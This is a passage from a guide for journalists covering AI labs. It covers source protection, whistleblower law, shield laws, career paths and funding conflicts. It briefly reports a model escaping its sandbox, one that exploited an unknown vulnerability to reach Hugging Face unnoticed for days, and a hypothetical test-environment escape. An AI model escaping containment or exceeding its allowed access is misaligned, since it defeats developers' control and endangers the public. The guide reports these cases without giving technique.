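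**Contact records.** Encryption hides what two people said, but other records may still show that they spoke. During Donald Trump's first term, the Justice Department sought phone and email records showing who had been in touch with reporters at CNN, The New York Times and The Washington Post. A lab has no such powers, though it can ask a court for records in a lawsuit. Both guides recommend Signal, which keeps little beyond a user's phone number, when the account was created and when the user last connected.

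The Intercept also advises the reporter and the source to delete their whole chat history and not to save each other as contacts. But the reporter may need some of those messages to defend the story in court, and destroying evidence after a legal demand arrives can be unlawful. It is best to agree with the newsroom's lawyer beforehand on what to keep.

Access logs can show who viewed, printed or downloaded a file. If four files leak and only one employee opened all four, the company will suspect that employee. It can also send each recipient of an email a slightly different version, so that an exact quotation identifies the recipient who leaked it. The Intercept recommends photographing the screen with a separate phone instead of taking a screenshot on a work device. Freedom of the Press Foundation suggests asking whether the reporter needs the file, since files can contain hidden details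 about their author.

A reporter should always examine a leaked document before publishing it. The reporter can remove the hidden data and compare the wording with a second person's copy, but neither step will catch every marking that could identify the source. The Intercept therefore advises reporters to summarize emails or quote them selectively, and generally not to publish whole documents. This protects the source but leaves readers less to check. Vox could publish key OpenAI documents with less risk partly because many departing employees had received similar ones.

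Freedom of the Press Foundation tells sources to be careful with anything that only they could know. The reporter should ask who else knows each fact. If the answer is nobody, the reporter can make the fact less precise, leave it out, or look for another person who can confirm it. For example, if one engineer was alone on shift when a model got out of its sandbox at 3:10 a.m., the story can say it happened "overnight."

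If only one employee objected to a safety test, that person will be the obvious suspect when a story about the test appears. A source in this position should tell the reporter about the objection before publication. The reporter can then look for others with the same concern, or build the story on facts that more people knew. Sometimes the only safe choice is to wait. The reporter also has to consider that the company may blame a colleague who never spoke to the press.

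Sources can also leave a record by asking a chatbot for advice. ChatGPT has referred people to The Signals Network, a group that supports whistleblowers, and its executive director, Halgand-Mishra, worries about how much they typed first. She warns in *Whistleblowers, Stop Talking to Generative AI Chatbots* that companies store these conversations and that courts have ordered companies and individuals to hand them over. Attorney-client privilege, which keeps a client's conversations with a lawyer confidential, would not necessarily cover the chats, even if the person later showed them to a lawyer. Lab employees have another reason to be careful, because the chatbot may belong to their employer.

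### Lawsuits and reputation

A company that identifies a source can sue the source for breach of contract or for disclosing a trade secret. A trade secret is information that is valuable because competitors don't have it and that the company takes reasonable steps to protect. Even if the company's case is weak, the source may have to pay for a lawyer just after losing a salary.

Few companies build frontier models, and the people who run them often know one another. A manager at another lab may admire a named whistleblower but not want to hire them. Mark MacGann, who leaked more than 100,000 records from Uber, advises potential whistleblowers to stay anonymous because being named "completely transforms your life," according to GIJN's *New Tools to Reduce the Risks for Whistleblowers*. A source's family can suffer too. Spouses in the San Francisco Bay Area often both work in AI, but California's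 law doesn't protect a whistleblower's relatives from retaliation, as LawAI's *Whistleblower Protections in SB 53* points out.

### What whistleblower law covers

The four laws that matter most here differ in whom an employee may tell.

| Law | Status | Whom an employee may tell | Covers telling a journalist? |
|---|---|---|---|
| California's SB 53 | In force since January 2026 | The Attorney General, federal authorities, managers, and colleagues with power to investigate | No |
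| AI Whistleblower Protection Act (US) | A bill, still before Congress in August 2026 | Regulators, law enforcement, Congress, and people inside the company | No |
| 18 U.S.C. 1833(b) (US trade-secret immunity) | In force since 2016 | Government officials and lawyers, in confidence, or a court, under seal | No |
| EU Whistleblower Directive, Article 15 | Adopted in 2019, and applies through national laws | The public, including through the press | Yes, under conditions |

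SB 53 bars frontier developers from punishing a "covered employee" for a protected report, or using a contract to prevent one, according to the text on FindLaw. The employee must have reasonable cause to believe that the company has broken the law's transparency rules or that its activities pose a catastrophic risk. Such a risk must be one that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people, or cause over $1 billion in damage, in a single incident of certain kinds, so a danger to 49 people would apparently not count, according to LawAI.

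SB 53 covers employees responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents. That could mean a few specialists or much of the staff, and LawAI says courts may have to decide. Late amendments narrowed the group, according to *California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections* (Winshell, 2025). Under an older California law, any employee can report a suspected violation of law, including a violation of SB 53, to a government agency or a manager. Neither law covers contractors, who often do safety testing for labs.

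SB 53 makes it easier to prove that a company fired someone in retaliation. In January 2026 OpenAI fired a safety executive within weeks of her objecting to a product launch. The company said it fired her for sexual discrimination against a male employee, which she denies, and Sayidali and colleagues note that retaliation would be hard to prove. When SB 53 applies, an employee only has to show that a protected report probably contributed to the punishment. The company must then prove, by clear and convincing evidence, that it would have acted the same way without the report. The state's fine for retaliation is at most $10,000 per violation, so the employee's own lawsuit is a greater threat to a large lab.

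The federal AI Whistleblower Protection Act would set a lower bar by protecting someone who reports a "substantial and specific danger" to public safety, public health or national security, even if nobody has broken a law, according to Bloomberg Government's *AI Needs Whistleblowers to Expose Problems as Technology Grows*. Senator Chuck Grassley introduced the bill in May 2025 with five cosponsors from both parties, as U.S. Congress' *AI Whistleblower Protection Act* (2025) shows. In June 2026, he and Senator Chris Coons proposed nearly identical protections as an amendment to the annual defense bill, which Congress treats as must-pass. Sayidali and colleagues use the Hugging Face breach to show the difference, saying it is unclear whether existing law would have protected an employee who had warned a government body about that danger beforehand.

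The bill would not protect an employee who gave the same warning to a newspaper. AIWI, a group that supports AI whistleblowers, wants Congress to add protection for public disclosure where reporting has failed or would be futile, or where the danger is imminent and serious. Courts are unlikely to add that protection themselves. The Sarbanes-Oxley Act, for example, protects employees of listed companies who report fraud to particular authorities or to managers. In *Tides v. Boeing* (2011), a federal appeals court ruled that the act did not protect two auditors whom Boeing had fired for talking to a Seattle newspaper.

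The trade-secret immunity in 18 U.S.C. 1833(b) also depends on who receives the information. An employee may reveal a trade secret in confidence to a government official or a lawyer, but only to report or investigate a suspected violation of law. Employers must mention this immunity in their confidentiality contracts, or they can't claim extra damages or legal fees from an employee they didn't notify. The immunity makes a lawyer a safer first contact than a reporter, but it may not help an employee worried about a model that is dangerous but legal.

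Article 15 of the EU directive is the exception. It protects people who make information public after an official report has brought no appropriate action in time, normally within three months. They may skip the official report if they reasonably believe there is an imminent or manifest danger to the public, or that reporting would bring retaliation or has little chance of working. The information must concern a breach of EU law in an area the directive covers, which includes the AI Act. An engineer in a lab's Dublin office might be able to rely on it, but one in San Francisco or London generally couldn't.

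Following these procedures can make it harder to stay anonymous. SB 53 requires the largest developers to offer an anonymous internal reporting channel, but LawAI thinks companies could often work out who had used it, and the law doesn't explicitly forbid them to try. If the employee later talks to a reporter, the company can use the internal report to identify them as the source. An employee who expects to need the law's protection should usually report internally first and keep proof. One who relies only on secrecy may be safer not complaining internally, though the company then loses a chance to fix the problem quietly.

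### What shield laws add

Shield laws limit when a court can force a journalist to name a source. California's shield law was tested after two websites, PowerPage and AppleInsider, published details in 2004 of an unreleased Apple device for recording music on a computer. Apple sued the unknown leakers and tried to get their names from the sites and from the company that handled PowerPage's email.

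In *O'Grady v. Superior Court* (2006), a California appeals court blocked both of Apple's attempts to identify a leaker. It held that a federal privacy law barred the email company from giving Apple the contents of messages for a civil lawsuit. It also held that the state's shield law covered people who gather and publish news online, which matters to anyone reporting on AI labs from a newsletter. The court also applied a constitutional test that required Apple to exhaust other ways of finding the leaker before turning to journalists. Apple had not met that requirement because it had interviewed employees but had not questioned them under oath.

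The ruling has limits. There is no general federal shield law, so judges could override a reporter's privilege more easily if a lab sued in federal court. The court's decision on email covered the contents of messages, and the privacy law gives weaker protection to records of who wrote to whom. Apple also remained free to investigate its own staff, and an employer can identify a source from its access logs even if the reporter refuses to name the person and wins in court.

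### Help for sources

A lawyer can read the source's contracts, say which disclosures the law protects, and sometimes approach an authority without naming the client. The lawyer should be independent of the newsroom, because the newsroom's own lawyers represent the publisher. The Signals Network, which arranges this kind of help, supported almost twice as many whistleblowers in 2025 as the year before, and the number of people contacting it rose by 268 percent.

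Psst, a newer nonprofit, is for people who have only part of a story or don't want to be the first to speak. They can put information in an encrypted digital safe, and Psst looks for colleagues at the same organization with matching concerns. It also offers free legal support. In its first year it received about 100 requests for help, including submissions to the safe from 55 employees, but its co-founder could point to only one match or so. Most people wanted to speak to a lawyer right away. More matches would give reporters a second source and companies more people to suspect.

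In *How to Prepare for the AI Whistleblowers*, Billy Perrigo, a journalist who has covered AI, argues that reporters should look after sources before, during and after publication. He gives the example of Daniel Motaung, a source for his story about Facebook's content moderators in Africa. The Signals Network gave Motaung independent legal advice and, after publication, psychological support. It has provided other sources with secure communications and temporary safe houses. An outside group is better placed than the reporter to give this help because it can advise a source against publication without losing a story.

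### Why labs keep some things confidential

Labs also have good reasons to keep secrets. A training method may have taken years and a lot of computing power to develop, and a competitor or a foreign government could copy it from a few pages. A report on a model's ability to help with biological weapons could include the instructions that evaluators were trying to stop the model from giving. The model that reached Hugging Face exploited a previously unknown software vulnerability, and publishing the technique before anyone had fixed the flaw would have helped other attackers.

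Secrecy can also make outside scrutiny possible. A lab will let a group such as METR see more if it trusts both the group and its own staff to keep the details private. OpenAI's point about trust is therefore reasonable in general, but without specifics it can't justify the firings. The fired researchers also want that scrutiny to continue, and they warned in their letter that OpenAI might use the dismissals to limit auditors' access. Aschenbrenner, whom OpenAI accused of leaking, had complained that the company didn't protect its secrets well enough.

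The company decides what counts as sensitive, and it may include things that are merely embarrassing. Reporters can often tell sensitive details from embarrassing ones by asking what readers need to know to judge the company's conduct. In the Hugging Face case, readers needed to know that the model got out and that OpenAI didn't notice for days, but they didn't need to see the code the model used.

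## Making a career of reporting on AI labs

A reporter with confidential sources needs an income during months of calls that produce nothing to print, and a lawyer if a company objects to a story. It also helps if strangers reply because they know the reporter's name or outlet. Some jobs on this beat provide all of this, but others provide only the income.

### Jobs, fellowships and newsletters

A staff job at a subscription outlet such as The Information usually offers the most support. The reporter is paid whether or not a tip works out, editors check the story, and the outlet hires the lawyers. Staying on one beat for years also gives sources time to decide whether to trust the reporter. The drawback is that a paywall limits who can read the work. The Information's *Trump Administration Asks OpenAI to Stagger Release of New Model* concerned a government request made on security grounds,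 but readers were asked to subscribe, at 25 percent off, to unlock it. Other outlets often summarize such exclusives, which spreads the main fact but gives readers less information for judging the sourcing.

Kelsey Piper took a less common route, through a grant-funded desk. She had blogged on Tumblr since her teens and, inspired by effective altruism, criticized activism that had no clear way of improving anything. She told McKenzie that Dylan Matthews of Vox liked the blog and offered her a job on Future Perfect, a new section for which he had found grant money. The grant let the section's writers worry less about audience size and choose subjects they thought important.

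Piper was covering OpenAI by 2018, about six years before her stories on its exit agreements. She says falling advertising revenue has left many other technology reporters with story quotas and little chance to develop expertise. A desk like Future Perfect has more time, but it depends on a funder who may lose interest.

The Tarbell Center for AI Journalism, a nonprofit launched in 2022, pays fellows to spend a year on AI journalism. According to its *Fellowship* page, they take a three-month remote course from June, attend a weeklong meeting, and then work in a newsroom from September to May. The salary is $75,000 to $120,000, depending on experience and the local cost of living. Senior fellows, who need at least seven years of professional experience, get $115,000 to $135,000.

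Tarbell accepts applications from both journalists and subject-matter experts. Past hosts include CBS News, Time and MIT Technology Review, and the current partner newsrooms are in seven cities, including San Francisco, London and Hong Kong. Tarbell rarely sponsors visas. People who applied by the November 22, 2026 deadline won't start in a newsroom until September 2027.

A fellow can call a lab employee on behalf of a well-known outlet without first getting a staff job there. But a nine-month fellowship is short for building confidential sources. An engineer who starts to trust a fellow in February may have something to tell in July, after the fellow has left. Some placements run for another year. Either way, the fellow and the newsroom should agree at the start who will keep the notes and honor the promises of confidentiality.

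Smaller grants suit reporters who already have an income. Tarbell also offers reporting grants of $1,000 to $20,000, which can pay for a freelancer's time, according to Roush's *Tarbell Center accepting AI fellowship applications* (2026). The Pulitzer Center, a nonprofit that funds journalism, gives its AI fellows up to $25,000 over ten months. Eight of the nine people in its 2026–27 class are based outside the United States, and they will study topics such as data centers, surveillance and governments' use of AI, according to the center's *As Big Tech's Warnings Make Headlines, Meet the New AI Accountability Fellows*. Little of this reporting depends on knowing people inside a frontier lab.

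An independent newsletter gives a reporter the most freedom but the least protection. Alex Heath started Sources in September 2025, after more than a decade covering technology for The Verge, The Information and Business Insider. He publishes two or three issues a week, mostly for paying subscribers, and also invites advertising. His example suggests doing this late in a career, because an experienced reporter who leaves an employer loses its legal department but keeps their contacts, while a beginner would have neither.

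### Garrison Lovely's career

Garrison Lovely was a source before he covered AI. In 2019 he published an anonymous essay about the consulting firm McKinsey, and he later became a named source on the firm. His 2023 cover story for The Nation, "Confessions of a McKinsey Whistleblower," was the magazine's fourth most popular that year, according to his newsletter, Obsolete. Unlike most reporters, he knows what it is like to decide whether to be named, as a nervous lab employee must.

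He has made a living from several kinds of work. As a freelancer, he has written about AI for outlets including The New York Times, Nature, Bloomberg and Time, and has also covered prisons, psychedelics and fish welfare. He was a reporter in residence at the Omidyar Network, a philanthropic organization. A grant from an AI safety fund partly supports Obsolete. His book, also called *Obsolete*, came out in September 2026.

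Much of Lovely's best-known reporting concerns OpenAI's attempt to free its business from the control of its nonprofit parent. The headlines and summaries in his *Original reporting*, along with his later posts, indicate what each story was mainly based on.

| Date | Subject | Main evidence | Needed an insider? |
|---|---|---|---|
| March 2025 | A ruling in Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI | The court's decision and legal experts | No |
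| April 17, 2025 | OpenAI's plan to end nonprofit control | Former employees, lawyers and people in philanthropy | Yes, former ones |
| April 23, 2025 | Former staff and Nobel laureates ask regulators to step in | An open letter | No |
| May 17, 2025 | The nonprofit board's loss of power | A letter from OpenAI that nobody had reported | Possibly, to supply the letter |
| May 22, 2025 | Anthropic's retreat from its safety commitments | The release of a model, compared with an earlier promise | Apparently not |
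| October 2025 | Regulators accept OpenAI's restructuring | The regulators' agreement with the company | No |

An insider may have told Lovely where to look in some of these cases, but a reporter without leaks can do a lot when a company needs permission from outsiders or has made promises in public. OpenAI's restructuring went through courts and state regulators, which produce documents. The Anthropic story depended on remembering what the company had promised and noticing that it had released the model anyway. Stories like these put no source at risk, and they give an employee who later has something to reveal a reason to choose the reporter who wrote them.

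Reporters can also use other people's leaks. In June 2026, after someone leaked OpenAI's financial data to Ed Zitron, a prominent critic of the industry, Lovely wrote a post arguing that the figures disproved the main claim behind Zitron's case that AI is a bubble. Lovely's post got more likes than any other in his listings.

But reporters can rarely learn from public documents why a company broke a promise or whether anyone inside objected, so they still need sources for that.

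Lovely is open about his opinions. According to its subtitle, his book explains how to stop the AI industry's race "to replace us." When lab employees called for tools to pace AI development in a July 2026 letter, he wrote that the letter was welcome but didn't go far enough. Employees who share his worries may be more willing to call him as a result, but an engineer who thinks they are exaggerated may not be, and Lovely would then have to work harder to hear that side.

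### The NBC dispute

In the fall of 2025, NBC News reported that OpenAI had made legal threats against nonprofits that criticized it. OpenAI had subpoenaed several groups. The founder of one, The Midas Project, said OpenAI wanted all of the group's communications with journalists, among others, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI accused of pressuring AI regulation advocates with subpoenas*. Jason Kwon, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, said the subpoenas were part of the company's court fight with Musk and were meant to uncover conflicts of interest or ties to competitors.

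OpenAI complained privately to NBC about who had paid the writer of an NBC story, Tani reported for Semafor in *AI critics funded AI coverage at top newsrooms* (2025). The writer was a Tarbell fellow, and Tarbell's funders included the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that warns about AI risk and was mentioned in the story. NBC then quietly added a disclosure of the connection. OpenAI declined to comment to Semafor.

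Cillian Crosson, Tarbell's executive director, replied that a strict firewall separates the center's funding from its fellows' work, and that Tarbell "never directs coverage, assignments, or angles." He called it telling that OpenAI had tried to discredit the reporting instead of addressing its findings. People familiar with the arrangements at NBC, Bloomberg and Vox Media, who would not speak on the record, also said the newsrooms' own editors supervise fellows.

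In Tani's account, OpenAI's complaint didn't point to any error, so it gave readers no reason to think the story was false. But NBC should have disclosed the funding from the start, because waiting for a complaint made an ordinary funding link look like something it had hidden. Crosson's answer was about who controls coverage, but even a newsroom with complete control should tell readers when a group in a story helps pay for the reporter.

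The Future of Life Institute's contribution was also small. It gave $150,000 of the roughly $26 million Tarbell has received since 2022, or less than 1 percent, according to Manifund's *Tarbell Center for AI Journalism*. Coefficient Giving, formerly Open Philanthropy, gave 89 percent. Tani notes that the foundation has ties to Anthropic, OpenAI's closest rival. Those ties probably matter more than the institute's grant to someone reading a fellow's story about either company. Coefficient Giving told Tani it had no involvement in coverage decisions.

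Critics made a broader case in the Washington Examiner's *Tech donors fund media fellowship shaping coverage of their pet issue*. The Examiner reviewed stories by Tarbell's 2025 fellows and found that AI safety and regulation were among their most frequent subjects. However, it didn't compare them with stories by other AI reporters, who also write about deepfakes, cheating and chatbots that harm vulnerable people. Its better point was about staffing, as NBC announced major layoffs in October 2025, a month after taking on a fellow whose salary somebody else paid. If outside money protects some reporting jobs while others disappear, funders can affect how much attention a subject gets without seeing any drafts.

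Fellowship programs can also affect who does the reporting. The education writer Stephen Downes argued that Tarbell had already used its influence when it selected the fellows. Tarbell says it looks for journalistic excellence and an understanding of AI, not ideological agreement. But it has advertised on the Effective Altruism Forum, where *Applications for the 2026 Tarbell Fellowship are open* sought people "thinking deeply about the implications of transformative artificial intelligence" and presented journalism as a way to hold AI labs accountable. People who respond to that are likely to take AI risk seriously already. An editorial firewall doesn't change that, though the newsrooms also interview candidates and can reject them.

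Tani thought fellows had produced newsworthy scoops, some critical of Anthropic as well as OpenAI, but that editors should think twice about accepting reporters paid by a group with a point of view. He disclosed that Semafor had briefly hosted a fellow and ended the arrangement without publishing any of the fellow's work.

Tarbell has since begun to fund whole desks. It will spend $10 million on journalism by the end of 2027 (Tani, 2026, *AI nonprofit will spend $10 million on journalism*). The first grants were $480,000 for an NPR podcast by Kevin Roose and Casey Newton and $250,000 for an NPR desk covering power and influence (Abu-Fadel, 2026, *Tarbell Center pledges $10 million for AI journalism by end of 2027*). Tarbell names donors who give more than $10,000 and asks partner newsrooms to disclose its support.

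OpenAI also funds journalism. Tofel (2026) reports in *How to Think About All That Funding from Open AI* that the company has given US newsrooms $25 million in cash over the last few years, far more than Microsoft or Google. Tofel opposes screening donors by their politics or business practices, because a newsroom that bans some donors invites doubt about whether it can cover them fairly and seems to endorse the rest. But he urges caution about OpenAI's money. A reporter who avoids Tarbell because of its funders may end up in a newsroom that takes money from a lab.

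### Friends, access and hostility

Funding is the easiest conflict to disclose because it leaves a record. Closeness to people in AI safety is harder to describe in a sentence at the end of a story, and it can help the reporting. Piper says that in 2018, journalists she talked to regarded OpenAI's plans to transform the world as standard startup hype. She took the plans seriously, as many people worried about AI did, so she examined the company more closely than she would have another startup.

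A reporter whose friends are safety researchers will mostly hear their side, which can be misleading. The reporter can partly correct for this by getting to know people who build and sell the products long before needing a quote from them.

Reporters can also come to depend on the companies they cover. Heath's interviews with executives such as Sam Altman and Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, are part of what he sells, and he lists OpenAI and Anthropic among the places where his subscribers work. A company that refused him interviews would hurt his business, though that doesn't mean he goes easy on them. The safest protection is to have enough sources outside the press office to keep publishing if it stops returning calls.

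OpenAI has bought a technology talk show. Chris Lehane, an OpenAI executive, told Semafor that the agreement included a commitment to editorial independence. The hosts' independence will be tested when they have a damaging story about OpenAI.

Some reporters feel pressure in the opposite direction. Piper told McKenzie that, according to several people who had recently left The New York Times, the message to its technology reporters was to look for things to hold companies to account for. She thought this crossed a line because it settled what kind of story to write before anyone had done the reporting. But she also said people still at the Times had told her they had felt no such pressure and would be outraged if they did.

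Both accounts may be true of different departments. Piper considered whether the former employees were just disgruntled, and found them mostly serious people whose judgment she respected. Still, she is reporting secondhand what a few unnamed people understood their editors to want, which is weak evidence of a policy. Many people in technology believe the policy exists anyway, and that makes them less willing to talk. McKenzie recalls a reporter who emailed tech employees to compliment their work. Some answered, and the next day's story mocked them. Those employees probably didn't reply to the next reporter who sent a friendly email.

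### Before choosing this work

Prospective reporters can test their technical literacy by reading a lab's safety policy and its report on a new model, writing a page on which promises applied and whether the company kept them, and asking a researcher to mark the mistakes. Some mistakes are normal. Those who find the exercise tedious will probably dislike the job, since much of it is reading such documents closely enough to ask a source a good question.

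Many stories fail. A reporter may spend three months on a model's escape from its test environment and then learn that researchers had deliberately left it a way out. A staff reporter is still paid for those months, but a freelancer who is paid on publication has earned nothing and may be tempted to publish a weaker version. Freelancers should have savings, a grant that covers their time, or other work that pays reliably. Reporters should also ask an editor how the newsroom treats someone who comes back and says the tip was wrong.

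Reporters need to arrange legal help before the first sensitive document arrives, because early decisions about copying it, storing it and contacting the company are hard to undo. Fellows should ask whether the host newsroom's lawyers will represent them, including after the placement ends. Freelancers should check whether their contract requires the publisher to pay for their defense or requires them to pay for the publisher's. A newsletter writer needs a media lawyer who has already agreed to help, and probably insurance. A reporter's messages can end up in a lawsuit that doesn't involve the reporter, as OpenAI's demand for The Midas Project's communications with journalists shows.

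A disclosure policy is easiest to write before there is anything awkward to disclose. *Editorial standards and ethics*, from the Tarbell publication Transformer, is a useful model. It states Transformer's core views on AI, names Coefficient Giving as its main funder and links to a list of the others. A reporter working alone can put the same information on one page, along with former employers, shares in AI companies, and any partner or close friend who works at a lab. If one of those people or funders has a part in a story, the story should mention the connection when it is published.
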